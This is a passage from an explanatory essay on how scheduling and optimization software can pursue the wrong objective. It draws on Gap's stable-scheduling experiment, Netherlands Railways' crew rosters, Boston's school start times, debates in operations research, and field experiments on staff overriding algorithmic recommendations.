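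The first row shows an upper limit that no real store could reach. With a forecast made a week ahead, the 7.02 percent gain in profit falls to 4.46 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Sales and Profitability in Retail Stores*, had lower figures of 6.15 percent for sales and 5.74 percent for profit.

Most of the gain depends on very short shifts, which few people want. If a retailer corrected its software's objective to count lost sales but still ignored the effect on workers' lives, the software might start scheduling two-hour shifts.

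These results also make it harder to blame software for understaffing. At this chain, a central program forecast sales and traffic, but store managers decided how many hours of work each day needed. Their bonuses depended on store profits, so they had good reason to get it right, but they still had too few people at the busiest times and too many about 40 percent of the time.

Head offices seem to have known even less. In another study, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, some stores could gain $28 in sales for each extra dollar they spent on staff, but most of the retailers had never considered raising sales this way. A researcher with traffic data did question the objective. Oliva, who helped write a paper on planning staff from customer traffic, told MIT Sloan that stores should set staffing levels for sales and profit instead of trying to minimize cost.

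### Steadier shifts at Gap

Gap let researchers study a different problem in retail scheduling, unstable schedules. Its software produced a new schedule every week, and part-time staff often could not predict their days, hours or pay. Most retailers assumed this was unavoidable if they wanted to match staffing to customer demand.

The experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Just before it began, Gap had told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they started. The researchers randomly assigned 25 stores to carry on as they were or to adopt further changes. Three stores that had helped to develop the changes joined the second group, which made 19 treated stores and 9 for comparison. In the treated stores:

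- staff could swap shifts through a phone app without asking a manager
- managers tried to use the same starting and finishing times every day
- managers tried to give each person the same shifts from week to week
- a core group of part-time staff could usually count on 20 hours or more
- 13 stores got extra staff at times when the data suggested they were losing sales.

Gap's software went on producing schedules as before, and managers in the treated stores usually overrode some or all of each one.

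Williams and colleagues reported in 2018 that median sales rose by 7 percent. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), gives a smaller and more reliable figure. Sales rose by 3.3 percent while hours of work fell by 1.8 percent, so sales per hour of work rose by 5.1 percent. These figures compare all the stores assigned to the programme with all the others, regardless of how well managers carried it out. Workers' sleep quality improved by 6 to 8 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality*.

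The programme changed schedules only slightly. Staff in treated stores still started or finished 41 percent of their shifts at least 15 minutes off the published time, compared with 46 percent without the programme. The effect on sales was surprisingly large for such a modest improvement, and the experiment cannot show which of the five changes was responsible. The extra staffing may have helped, although it cost only about $31,200. About half of the part-time staff wanted more hours, which the programme did not provide on average.

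When the study ended, Gap shortened the notice period from two weeks to ten days. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. The researchers had warned that a company-wide change might require new software, which may be part of the reason.

### What Gap's store managers knew

From the researchers' first interviews on, store managers complained that head office gave them too few hours. They also knew that the software treated workers as interchangeable. It could send a good cashier home and leave the till to someone who did not know which discount codes had expired. Managers could correct a schedule by hand, but they could not copy a good one into the following week in the program.

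Head office did not take these complaints very seriously at first. Some people there called them "emotional scheduling," a phrase that software vendors had promoted. One vendor, Kronos, advised retailers not to change their staffing models based on anecdotes from stores. This is reasonable advice about a single anecdote, but it also gives head office a reason to ignore a fault that every store reports. Williams and colleagues apply the term *agency misattribution*, from organizational research, which means blaming a disagreement on colleagues' personalities when the cause is that the two sides have different information. They had the impression that head office became more willing to listen during the study.

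The managers blamed head office as well as the software. Changes in customer traffic explained just 30 percent of the week-to-week variation in a store's payroll hours, and managers traced much of the rest to head office. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to change the window display three times in a week because of new promotions. A visit by senior executives could require 100 to 150 extra hours, and one manager spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place.

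Williams and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining 70 percent came from head office, from the software, or from staff who called in sick. But head office clearly caused some of the instability, and better software would not have removed that part. If 11 boxes arrive instead of 250, someone has to redo the roster whatever objective the program uses. A company that heard only "the schedules are bad" might have bought a new program and kept changing its promotions at the last minute.

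The managers' knowledge had limits. Many had feared they could not publish schedules two weeks ahead, but nearly 90 percent of schedules met that deadline. They also had no way of knowing how much unstable schedules cost. The programme added about $6 to average sales of $125 per hour of work, but sales per hour varied so much from week to week that a manager could hardly have noticed the increase, and it took an experiment with 28 stores to detect it.

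There is little sign that Gap's managers had forgotten how to make a roster. They had stayed in practice because the software's schedules needed so much correction. Steadier shifts made scheduling quicker, and one large store cut the time it took from three days to four hours. At another retailer, managers edited 70 percent of the computer's schedules, according to a study that Williams and colleagues cite.

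Recent evidence supports this, but there is little of it. Indeavor's *Workforce Analytics* mentions a Harvard Business School study in which people had to correct AI-made schedules on a massive scale. Indeavor blames bad input data and sells software to fix it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, found that managers still play a large part in handling discrepancies in the algorithm's productivity measurements. Workers also turned to online communities to make sense of the system. Both accounts suggest that people still have many corrections to make, but neither tested whether managers who have only worked with such software could plan well without it.

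### The Dutch train crews

Netherlands Railways faced a much louder objection. The company employed more than 6,500 drivers and conductors at 29 depots and ran about 5,000 trains each workday. Until 2000, its planners drew up the crews' *duties* (one person's work for one day) mostly by hand. They then began using a program called TURNI.

Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues (2004), several of whom worked for the railway or its suppliers, describe the dispute in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways*. Managers wanted trains to run on time, and a late train can delay the next one when crews move between them. They therefore decided that each crew should work on fewer routes and normally change trains only at the meal break. Crews nicknamed the system "Church Circles," after going round and round the local church.

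The unions had taken part in the preparations, and no obstacles seemed to remain. But when drivers and conductors learned the details early in 2001, they objected that the work would be monotonous. Conductors added that a few depots would get nearly all the lines where passengers were aggressive. Some crews also suspected that managers were preparing to privatize unprofitable lines. Before the new duties had started, crews went on strike for several days.

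In April 2001 the two sides agreed that Church Circles would go ahead in June, but that the Works Council, the employees' elected body, could develop an alternative. If managers rejected it, an arbitrator would decide. The council hired consultants, who talked with 700 employees and chose 300 at random to attend a series of two-day conferences. Analysts turned participants' preferences into settings for TURNI and brought the results back to the next conference. They ran the program hundreds of times. In May 2002 the council chose a plan called "Sharing Sweet and Sour," and managers accepted it after long negotiations. "Sweet" meant varied routes and intercity trains, and "sour" meant old trains and lines with a lot of aggression.

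To put the plan into the program, the analysts had to express it in numbers. TURNI chooses from millions of possible duties. Let *x*(*d*) be 1 if it selects duty *d* and 0 if it does not. It looks for the smallest value of

sum over all duties of cost(*d*) × *x*(*d*)

such that at least one selected duty covers every train trip. The cost mainly reflects the number of duties, so the program tries to run the trains with as few people as possible. The new rules entered mostly as constraints on each depot, including a minimum number of routes and a maximum share of work on lines with a lot of aggression. The analysts could also add a penalty to the cost for an unfair division.

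To measure monotony, they invented a ratio:

*R*(*d*) = number of routes in duty *d* / number of different routes in duty *d*

A driver who covers 12 routes in a day, but only 2 different ones, has a ratio of 6. The average at each depot had to stay below 3, and the average for the whole railway below 2.7. The depot rule fits into the model because an average is no more than 3 exactly when

sum over the depot's duties of (*R*(*d*) − 3) × *x*(*d*) ≤ 0

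For example, it takes two duties with a ratio of 1.5 to balance one with a ratio of 6. The railway and the Works Council negotiated the limits, and TURNI showed how each choice would affect the number of duties.

The new system began in December 2002. The railway had 3.2 percent more work to cover in the 2004 timetable than in 2003 but needed only 1.2 percent more duties, which saved over $7 million a year. Managers gave up part of that saving to make the duties more acceptable, leaving about $4.8 million. Duties in both years followed the new rules, so the saving shows that planners got better at working within those rules, not that the rules were cheaper than Church Circles. Punctuality also rose, from about 80 to 85 percent, but the railway had bought more reliable trains and the government had improved track maintenance.

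Sweet and Sour also had drawbacks. Traffic controllers found it harder to reorganize crews after a serious disruption. Some depots lost pleasant work or had to deal with more aggressive passengers, because the plan spread the aggression among depots without reducing it. But Koot (2023), in *An ALNS Heuristic for the Dynamic Railway Crew Planning Problem*, described the rules as still in use, and Van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022) could still explain their purpose, which was to allocate work fairly among depots. Unlike La Poste's standard times, the numbers in these rules have a published rationale.

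TURNI had also produced the duties for Church Circles, so planners used the same program for both objectives. It made the second objective practical, because planners could hardly have applied such complicated rules by hand. The crews could recognize a bad objective without being able to plan a timetable, but they needed the program to find out whether the railway could afford a better one.

### When is an objection a warning?

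Staff sometimes object to good plans for reasons of their own. Suppose that 20 plans out of 100 serve a bad objective, and that staff object to 18 of those and to 40 of the 80 good ones. Only 18 of the 58 objections, or 31 percent, concern a plan with a bad objective, so a manager should investigate before changing the plan. But if staff do not object, the chance that the objective is bad falls from 20 percent to 2 in 42, or about 5 percent.

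Now suppose that staff are afraid to speak, and object to only 4 of the bad plans and 8 of the good ones. An objection means about as much as before, since 4 of the 12 are justified. But silence now means almost nothing, because 16 of the 88 plans that nobody objects to are bad. That is 18 percent, hardly better than the 20 percent the manager started with. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an organization that discourages complaints can no longer be reassured by not hearing any.

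The Dutch railway's discussions with 700 people revealed which complaints were common, and choosing the 300 at random kept the loudest critics from speaking for everyone. Union representatives had not stopped Church Circles while it was a set of principles, but crews recognized the problem once they saw what their own days would look like. An employer that wants to know whether an objective is sound may learn more by showing people a sample roster than by asking them to approve a policy.

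In American retail, the pressure came from workers, campaigners and public officials. Moneywise reports that workers have been warning about algorithmic scheduling for over a decade. Unions and other campaigners pushed for more stable hours, and places including San Francisco, Seattle and New York City passed scheduling laws. In 2015 New York's attorney general challenged on-call shifts under state pay rules, and eight other attorneys general joined in the next year. All 15 retailers they approached either dropped the practice or promised to. The officials could impose a limit on behalf of people the objective left out, without having to show that on-call shifts hurt profits.

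In both cases the planning office had probably never known how it felt to work the same line all day, or what happened in a store when the boxes failed to arrive. Crews and store managers learned these things by living with the plans, and software did not take that experience away. At Gap, though, people kept leaving and taking their experience with them. About a third of the sales staff had been there for less than six months. A Dutch driver who disliked a roster could join a strike that stopped the trains, but a part-time shop assistant was more likely to find another job, and head office would learn only that the position was vacant.

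## Does operations research help people question objectives?

Operations research is the discipline behind optimization software. It began in Britain in the late 1930s, when scientists studied how the armed forces could use their equipment better, and later spread through government and industry. Choosing objectives is a large part of the work, so operations researchers ought to be good at noticing bad ones, but they have argued for more than seventy years about whether they are.

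In one wartime study, analysts recognized that the number of aircraft shot down was a poor measure of a gun's value to a merchant ship, and they worked out what to measure instead. The ships' expensive anti-aircraft guns seemed useless because they shot down the attacker in only 4 percent of attacks. According to the Naval Gazing blog post *OR in the Atlantic*, the analysts then realized that a gun could also protect a ship by keeping the aircraft at a distance and spoiling its aim. They went back to the records and found that firing on the attacker made level bombing less dangerous to the ship.

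### The first criterion that comes to mind

Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, thought such care was rare. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that occurred to them. He used "criterion" to mean the test that picks out the best policy, which is close to what operations researchers now call an objective. He wrote that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

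Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, suggested that analysts avoided the question of which criterion to use because the choice involves value judgments, which they considered unscientific. They preferred to write about mathematical technique, although in his experience the results depended far more on the criterion than on the model. Some let the client choose the criterion. Others had a computer optimize for every measure they could think of, a habit Hitch called "mechanitis," using a word from the mathematician Bernard Koopman.

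Hitch's example was a screen of warships that protects merchant shipping from submarines. If analysts look only for the plan that gives submarines the smallest chance of getting through, the best one is to keep every ship in harbour. If they rule that out, the answer is probably a very dense screen. But dense screens use up the escorts, so too little shipping crosses the Atlantic. The analysts could add another constraint, but Hitch advised them to distrust any criterion that needs repeated constraints to avoid absurd results.

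Minimizing van minutes is a criterion of this kind. With no constraints, the best plan is to leave the van at the depot. The agency has to require that every rider travels, then add pickup windows, then perhaps a limit on ride time. Nearly every scheduling model needs constraints, so this test would also flag many sound models. Asking what each constraint is meant to prevent is still useful, because the answers list things the objective leaves out.

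Departments can choose criteria that suit them but harm the organization. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, describes a machinery firm whose delivery department wants the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. If it buys trucks, the firm's other goods may have to travel in part-filled railway wagons at a higher rate, which another department pays. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal and raises its neighbours' laundry bills. He thought organizations had to make decisions piecemeal because nobody can compare every option at once. Each department therefore has to know what the rest of the firm is trying to do.

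RAND itself had trouble with criteria. In March 1950 it finished a study that compared 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. According to *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a history from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, the study judged them by ratios such as damage per aircrew lost. It recommended turboprop bombers over jets, and the proposal met resistance on theoretical and practical grounds. The study had also assumed a tight budget, but the Korean War began that June and the defence budget more than tripled.

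Hitch and McKean later pointed out that a ratio can hide the absolute size of a gain or a cost. Suppose one paratransit service carries 10 riders in 4 van hours and another carries 90 riders in 50. The small service carries more riders per hour, 2.5 to 1.8, but 80 fewer people get a ride. Metro Mobility's target of 1.6 passengers an hour was also a ratio, but it did little harm of this kind, partly because federal law bars agencies from turning riders away.

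### Solving the wrong problem

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error, raising a false alarm and missing a real effect. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, added a third, the probability of working on the wrong problem instead of the right one. Re-optimization does not reduce this probability, because it only solves the same problem again.

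It is hard to see how anyone could calculate this probability, since they would need a list of all the problems they might have solved and someone to say which was the right one. Mitroff and Silvers (2009), in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, accept that people can never be sure they have the right problem, but think there are warning signs. Professional training is one likely reason people choose the wrong problem. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* observes that specialists tend to see a client's trouble in terms of their own field, so an industrial engineer may find an inefficient flow of materials where a colleague finds a badly designed organization. Similarly, a firm that sells rostering software will probably blame a clothing chain's trouble on rostering, even if the cause is that head office keeps changing its promotions.

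Factory scheduling shows how a textbook problem can differ from a real one. In the textbook *job-shop problem*, each job must visit certain machines in a certain order, each machine handles one job at a time, and the task is to find the best sequence, for example the one that finishes all the jobs soonest. McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988), in *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory: What Is Relevant?*, compared this with scheduling in working factories. The theory assumes that the jobs, machines and processing times are known and fixed. Real schedulers work with incomplete information in a shop that changes all day, and they have goals that conflict or that nobody has written down. The researchers thought the textbook problem was so different from real scheduling that it might need another name.

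For example, a scheduler may give a newly repaired machine an unimportant job first, in case the repair does not hold. The model records only that the machine is available. This supports the idea that people who plan by hand learn things a model omits, as the Los Angeles dispatchers did. But this knowledge mostly concerns parameters and constraints, and knowing about repairs does not make someone good at noticing that the factory is pursuing the wrong goal. The example also does not show that the scheduler's plans are better overall than a computer's.

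### Ackoff and his critics

The harshest attack on operations research came from Ackoff, one of its founders. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) criticized both the field's practice of optimization and its pursuit of objectivity. His best-known line was that American operations research "is dead even though it has yet to be buried." INFORMS (2009), the American professional society, repeated it in its obituary of him.

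*The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) sets out Ackoff's argument that practitioners, who had once taken problems as they came, now "sought, selected and distorted" them to fit their favourite techniques. Ackoff said managers face "messes," tangles of connected problems that affect many people with conflicting aims, and an analyst who isolates one tidy piece and optimizes it may do no good. He wanted analysts to plan with people rather than for them. In a passage quoted in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), he held universities and professional societies mainly responsible, and himself partly responsible because he had helped to start both.

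If Ackoff was right, the people who write objectives had learned techniques and lost the habit of finding out what the problem was. That would resemble skill erosion, and software would have had little to do with it. But he was giving an insider's opinion and had not measured how analysts worked before. Hitch had complained about casually chosen criteria in 1953, during Ackoff's supposed golden age, so the ability to question objectives may never have been common.

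Some colleagues agreed with Ackoff. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* admitted that operations researchers knew all about messes but kept inserting their models into them. Others pointed out that the profession was still alive. In a column published by INFORMS (2010), an old analyst recalls asking Ackoff how far he would trust a doctor who had pronounced the same patient dead three times, at ten-year intervals. But the profession's survival does not refute Ackoff's criticism, because a profession can survive for a long time by solving the wrong problems for clients who are happy to pay.

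Pidd thought Ackoff was half right. Messes did need a different approach, but highly mathematical models also turned out to matter in big decisions, such as those about pricing. Ackoff's criticism was also aimed mainly at American academics. Practitioners surveyed by the British society in the 1980s reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques and said they needed political skill to get anything done.

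Pidd argued that analysts can use rationality as a weapon. Analysts who believe they have considered all the data and made no mistakes may conclude that anyone who rejects their answer is irrational, and that all they can do is explain it again. People at Gap's head office did much the same when they dismissed store managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling."

### Agreeing on the problem first

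*Problem-structuring methods*, which Pidd calls "soft OR," are an attempt to do better. A group uses them to work out what its problem is before anyone builds a model. The best known is the soft systems methodology of Peter Checkland, a British management scientist. Participants describe the same activity from several points of view, answering six questions each time. Two people connected with a paratransit agency might answer like this:

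| | Budget officer | Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers: who gains or suffers? | Taxpayers | Riders |
| Actors: who does the work? | Contractors | Drivers and dispatchers |
| Transformation: what does the activity change? | Booked trips become completed trips | People at home get to where they need to be, in reasonable time |
| Worldview: why does that make sense? | The law demands a service, so it should be cheap | Disabled people should be able to travel about as easily as anyone else |
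| Owners: who could shut it down? | The council | The council |
| Environment: what must it take as given? | The budget and federal rules | Roads, weather and federal rules |

The budget officer's answers lead to an objective like van minutes, while the rider's lead to one that counts the whole journey. Neither person needs to mention an equation, and their disagreement appears before an engineer has worked on the software for a year.

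There is less evidence that these methods improve decisions. Pidd had only informal reports that academics and practitioners were using them. He mentions the suspicion that they are merely a written version of what intelligent practitioners do anyway, though he thought there was more to them. The methods also need someone to run them, and many British companies closed their central operations research groups in the 1980s and 1990s. The staff moved to other departments or consultancies, or lost their jobs. A consultant hired to cut van hours may find it awkward to ask whether van hours are the right thing to cut.

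### What a written objective makes visible

Optimization may also make objectives easier to question. A dispatcher who plans by hand keeps priorities in their head, where riders cannot inspect them. To use software, someone has to write those priorities down. Laufer and colleagues argue that listing a model's assumptions one by one makes its hidden value judgments easier to identify and discuss. Software can also calculate how much a rule worsens a plan, or reveal waste that nobody had noticed, as ORION did at UPS.

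Take an agency with 100 van hours a day. In an hour, a van can carry two riders who share or one who travels direct. The agency wants to carry as many people as possible but guarantees at least 20 direct rides. If *s* is the number of hours spent on shared rides and *d* the number on direct ones, it looks for the largest value of

2*s* + *d*

such that *s* + *d* ≤ 100 and *d* ≥ 20. The answer is 80 shared hours and 20 direct ones, which carries 180 people. With 101 van hours it could carry 182. If it guaranteed 21 direct rides, it could carry only 179. These differences are *shadow prices*: an extra van hour is worth two riders, and each guaranteed direct ride costs one. Software for linear problems like this produces them along with the plan, so a rider who asks why there are only 20 direct rides can get a definite answer.

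But that answer is in units of the objective. The agency in this example counts a ninety-minute ride the same as a ten-minute one, so the answer leaves out the main reason to offer a direct ride. Shadow prices also hold only for small changes, and most routing problems don't have such simple ones because they involve many yes-or-no choices. Planners have to change the constraint and solve the problem again. Users need to know these limits, but *Optimization Software Pitfalls*, a paper on teaching business students, found very little about such problems in the discipline's literature.

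Solving the problem repeatedly with different limits gives a *trade-off curve*. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Longest ride allowed | Vans needed | Extra vans for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 40 | n/a |
| 75 minutes | 41 | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 43 | 2 |
| 45 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 70 | 20 |

A council that had always assumed it could not afford shorter rides would see that it can cut the ride limit from 90 minutes to 60 by adding three vans. It would also see why a 30-minute limit would require much more.

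Hitch and McKean disagreed somewhat about such curves. Hitch thought that an analyst could often do better than draw the curve and let the client pick a point, because clients may not understand what they are choosing. McKean agreed that analysts should normally recommend something, but compared part of their work to consumer research, which describes the features of several television sets and lets the buyer choose. McKean's comparison seems the better guide for a public service, because the analyst was not elected to decide how long Ortiz should spend in a van.

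A curve can only show quantities that someone has thought to plot. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) imagine a company that gives its staff time slots at the water cooler, which ends the conversations there as well as the queues. They propose adding weighted terms to the objective for harms and benefits to people it leaves out. This could work, but somebody has to notice that the conversations mattered before anyone can give them a weight.

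### Plans that are nearly as good

The American engineer E. Downey Brill developed a method for cases where nobody has yet noticed that the objective leaves out an aim. He argued in 1979 that models of public problems always leave out some aims, so a plan that scores slightly worse on the stated objective may be better overall. Planners, he argued, should therefore see several such plans that differ as much as possible. In 1982 Brill, Chang and Hopkins described a way to find them, called Hop, Skip and Jump. The planner finds the plan that scores best and decides how much worse an acceptable plan may score. The software then finds the acceptable plan that shares the fewest choices with those already found, and the planner repeats this step until it produces nothing new.

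Suppose a school district has three schools that each need 10 buses. If they all open at once, it needs 30. If they open an hour apart, the same bus can serve all three, provided that it can cross town in time. The six possible timetables, again with invented numbers, are:

| Opens 7:30 | Opens 8:30 | Opens 9:30 | Buses | Choices shared with the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Middle | Primary | 10 | 3 |
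| Primary | Middle | High | 11 | 1 |
| High | Primary | Middle | 11 | 1 |
| Middle | Primary | High | 11 | 0 |
| Middle | High | Primary | 12 | 1 |
| Primary | High | Middle | 13 | 0 |

Ordinary optimization returns the first row. If the district will accept up to 11 buses, Brill's method returns the fourth, in which every school has a different time. Let *x*(school, time) be 1 if a school opens at that time and 0 if it does not. The software is looking for the smallest value of

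*x*(High, 7:30) + *x*(Middle, 8:30) + *x*(Primary, 9:30)

among timetables that need no more than 11 buses.

A doctor comparing the two timetables might say that letting teenagers sleep is worth one extra bus, even though the model didn't include sleep. But the doctor had to know something about teenagers to prefer the second timetable. A dispatcher who has lost touch with the riders could compare two van plans and see only different orders of stops. The method therefore depends on having knowledgeable people to react to the alternatives.

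### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public school district, which had more than 100 schools, ran a competition for better bus routes, and a team from MIT won. *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the new routes let the district run 50 fewer buses and saved $5 million a year while maintaining the quality of service.

The team then turned to start times. These are harder to plan because the right time for one school depends on the times of all the others. In simplified form, the transport part of the objective is

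sum over pairs of schools *i*, *j* and times *s*, *t* of *c*(*i*, *s*, *j*, *t*) × *x*(*i*, *s*) × *x*(*j*, *t*)

where *x*(*i*, *s*) is 1 if school *i* opens at time *s*, and *c* estimates how well the two schools can share buses at those times. The model weighed this cost against other aims, including later starts for teenagers and earlier finishes for young children. The researchers could produce different timetables by changing the weights.

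In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of school start times in 30 years. The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from roughly three quarters to well under a tenth. But most schools would have had to change their times, and some elementary schools would have opened at 7:15. When the district published the list, parents protested that the new times clashed with their jobs and childcare. The superintendent withdrew the plan before the end of the month. The bus routes had caused no comparable protests and stayed in use.

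The explicit trade-offs probably did little to help the public object. The list of schools and times helped parents more, because they could see from it what a 7:15 start would do to their mornings without studying a trade-off curve. Dutch train crews likewise rebelled once they saw what their own days would look like. The researchers and officials could compare many timetables, but families got one finished plan to accept or oppose. If the district had published three or four very different timetables with the cost of each, as Brill recommended, parents could have argued about which was best, though some would still have been angry.

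The protest also does not prove that the objective was bad. The people hurt by any large change to start times know it at once, while the benefits to sleepy teenagers are spread thinly and arrive later. Defenders of the plan argued that the old timetable had favoured whiter and better-off schools. If so, the written objective was at a disadvantage, because its opponents could point to its authors and its results. The old times, which Boston kept, had built up over decades and had no formula to attack.

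None of this involved lost skill. The families had the knowledge that mattered, and the district's planners had probably never had it.

### Too many goals at once

A district could respond to a protest like Boston's by adding a goal for every complaint. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) simulated what happens to managers who have to pursue many goals at once.

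Their imaginary firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions. Each option contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to every goal, and the firm's score on a goal is the average over all its decisions. In each period the firm tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if none of its scores falls. The researchers ran the simulation 250 times, for 250 periods each. With one goal, the firm's score rose from 0.5 to about 0.66. With two goals it reached only 0.58, and with eight it did not improve.

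A short calculation for the simplest version, in which decisions do not affect each other, gives the same results. With *G* goals, one option beats the other on every goal with probability 2^(1 − *G*). In that case the firm ends up with the better option, which is worth 2/3 on average. Otherwise it keeps what it had, worth 1/2. Its expected score is therefore

1/2 + 2^(1 − *G*)/6

which is 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight. With eight goals, only one decision in 128 has an option that is better on all of them, so the firm almost never finds a change that everyone will accept.

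Ethiraj and Levinthal then gave managers only some of the goals, in a version where decisions did affect each other. The whole firm could follow one goal throughout, switch to a new goal periodically, or give each of its four departments different goals. All three arrangements beat pursuing every goal at once, even though they still scored the firm on all of the goals. With eight goals, dividing them among departments worked best. When goals conflicted, however, switching between them worked better than sticking to one, which hurt the others.

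The result depends on the assumption that managers cannot add goals up. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite much psychological evidence that people are bad at this, and they acknowledge that the problem would be trivial if managers could do it. In the simple version, a firm that accepted any change that raised the average of its eight goals would score about 0.56, compared with 0.52 if it followed a single goal and 0.50 if it insisted that no goal suffer. Optimization software adds goals up once someone has chosen the weights, so it can handle eight goals without getting stuck. This is an argument for using it when a committee cannot agree on any change.

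The simulation is less informative about questioning objectives, because its managers have no wrong or missing goals to discover. A real department with a single goal may get more done for the same reason the simulated ones did. But if its staff never hear about the other goals, they will find it harder to tell when theirs has become the wrong one.

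## Is staff judgment worth keeping, and what keeps it?

Keeping people who can notice a bad objective takes training and time, and means accepting some poor decisions. It is worthwhile only if their judgment is good, and there is a serious case that it often isn't. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. It adds that agencies which rely on such oversight get a false sense of security.

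One way to test staff judgment is to let some employees override the software, stop others from doing so, and compare the results. The best experiments of this kind come from retailers that use software to choose what to stock and what to charge.

### When staff overrule the software

A car parts retailer ran an experiment in which its merchants could change a data-driven tool's recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that the merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 percent. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products.

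*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, in FM magazine, describes a study by Choi, Forker and colleagues of how managers at a car parts retailer decided which parts each store should carry. In the one product category they examined, managers overrode the software's recommendation 48 percent of the time. Overrides that were probably mistakes made up 38 percent of all decisions, or about four in five overrides. Managers also failed to step in on about 10 percent of decisions where they might have improved the result. Their judgment was most useful for new parts and parts with erratic demand, where past sales are a poor guide.

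Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a compromise at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines. They assigned 553 workers to one of three rules for changing the software's restocking plans: no changes, any changes, or reductions to the planned quantity of at most two products per machine. Allowing any changes cut inventory by 1.95 percent but also cut sales by 1.19 percent. The two-product limit cut inventory by 1.28 percent without hurting sales, because workers chose better products to change.

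The fashion retailer Zalando found a similar mixture of good and bad overrides. Its software sets a discount for each country. Category managers, who know the fashion trade, can override it with a deeper discount, but they must use the same one in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the company. The first covered 32,000 products and blocked some of the overrides that a formula predicted would do badly, and profits rose. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, because the company lost good overrides along with bad ones.

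One experiment clearly favoured staff judgment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that merchants at a spare parts chain raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. The merchants changed the sales forecast, which the inventory software then used to calculate stock. They may have been better at judging demand than at turning that judgment into an order. But no experiment directly compared changing forecasts with changing orders, so other differences between the studies could also explain the opposite results.

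Staff judgment has shown only a slight benefit in forecasting research. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, perhaps because people hope for sales, while large downward ones usually helped.

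### Information and noise

An override can be well informed and still make a forecast worse. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix sets out the condition. Let *ε* be the error in the software's forecast and *η* the change that a merchant makes to it. The variance of the new error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The middle term is the extra scatter that comes from having a person change the numbers at all. The last term is negative when the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. If the changes are right on average, they help only when

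cov(*ε*, *η*) < −var(*η*)/2

Suppose software predicts how long van runs will take and is always wrong by 10 minutes, too high as often as too low. A dispatcher knows the roads well enough to adjust in the right direction 70 percent of the time. Without any adjustment, the average squared error is 100. If the dispatcher changes each prediction by 4 minutes, the error is 6 minutes on 70 percent of runs and 14 on the rest, and the average squared error falls to 84. If the dispatcher changes each prediction by 10 minutes, 70 percent become exactly right but the rest are wrong by 20 minutes, and the average rises to 120. The dispatcher knows the same amount in both cases, but any change of more than 8 minutes makes the average squared error higher than it would be with no adjustment.

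The spare parts merchants easily met the condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors, but the covariance term reduced it by 4,130. About two thirds of the extra profit from their changes came from the tenth of products with the highest margins, and in three of the lower-margin tenths the changes slightly reduced profits. The merchants cut the average squared error by about 60 percent for growing products but hardly changed it for established ones, although they also overrode the forecasts for around four fifths of those.

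Staff are therefore most useful where the software has little history to learn from or where they can see something it has no data on. They do the most harm by tinkering with routine decisions. The limit of two overrides per vending machine worked because it made staff save their overrides for the cases they were most sure about.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the gains from limited overrides were largest among experienced workers. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery service Instacart, in which experience strongly affected who benefited from the software's guidance. If an organization stops producing experienced people, its overrides will probably get worse, and a later experiment may then show that staff should not make any. Neither study shows whether people need to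 plan by hand to gain this experience or can gain it by working alongside the software.

### Overrides that lower the score

All of these experiments measured overrides by their effect on profit, sales, stock or forecast accuracy. That is reasonable if those are the company's only goals. If the objective is wrong, an override can worsen these measures and still be right.

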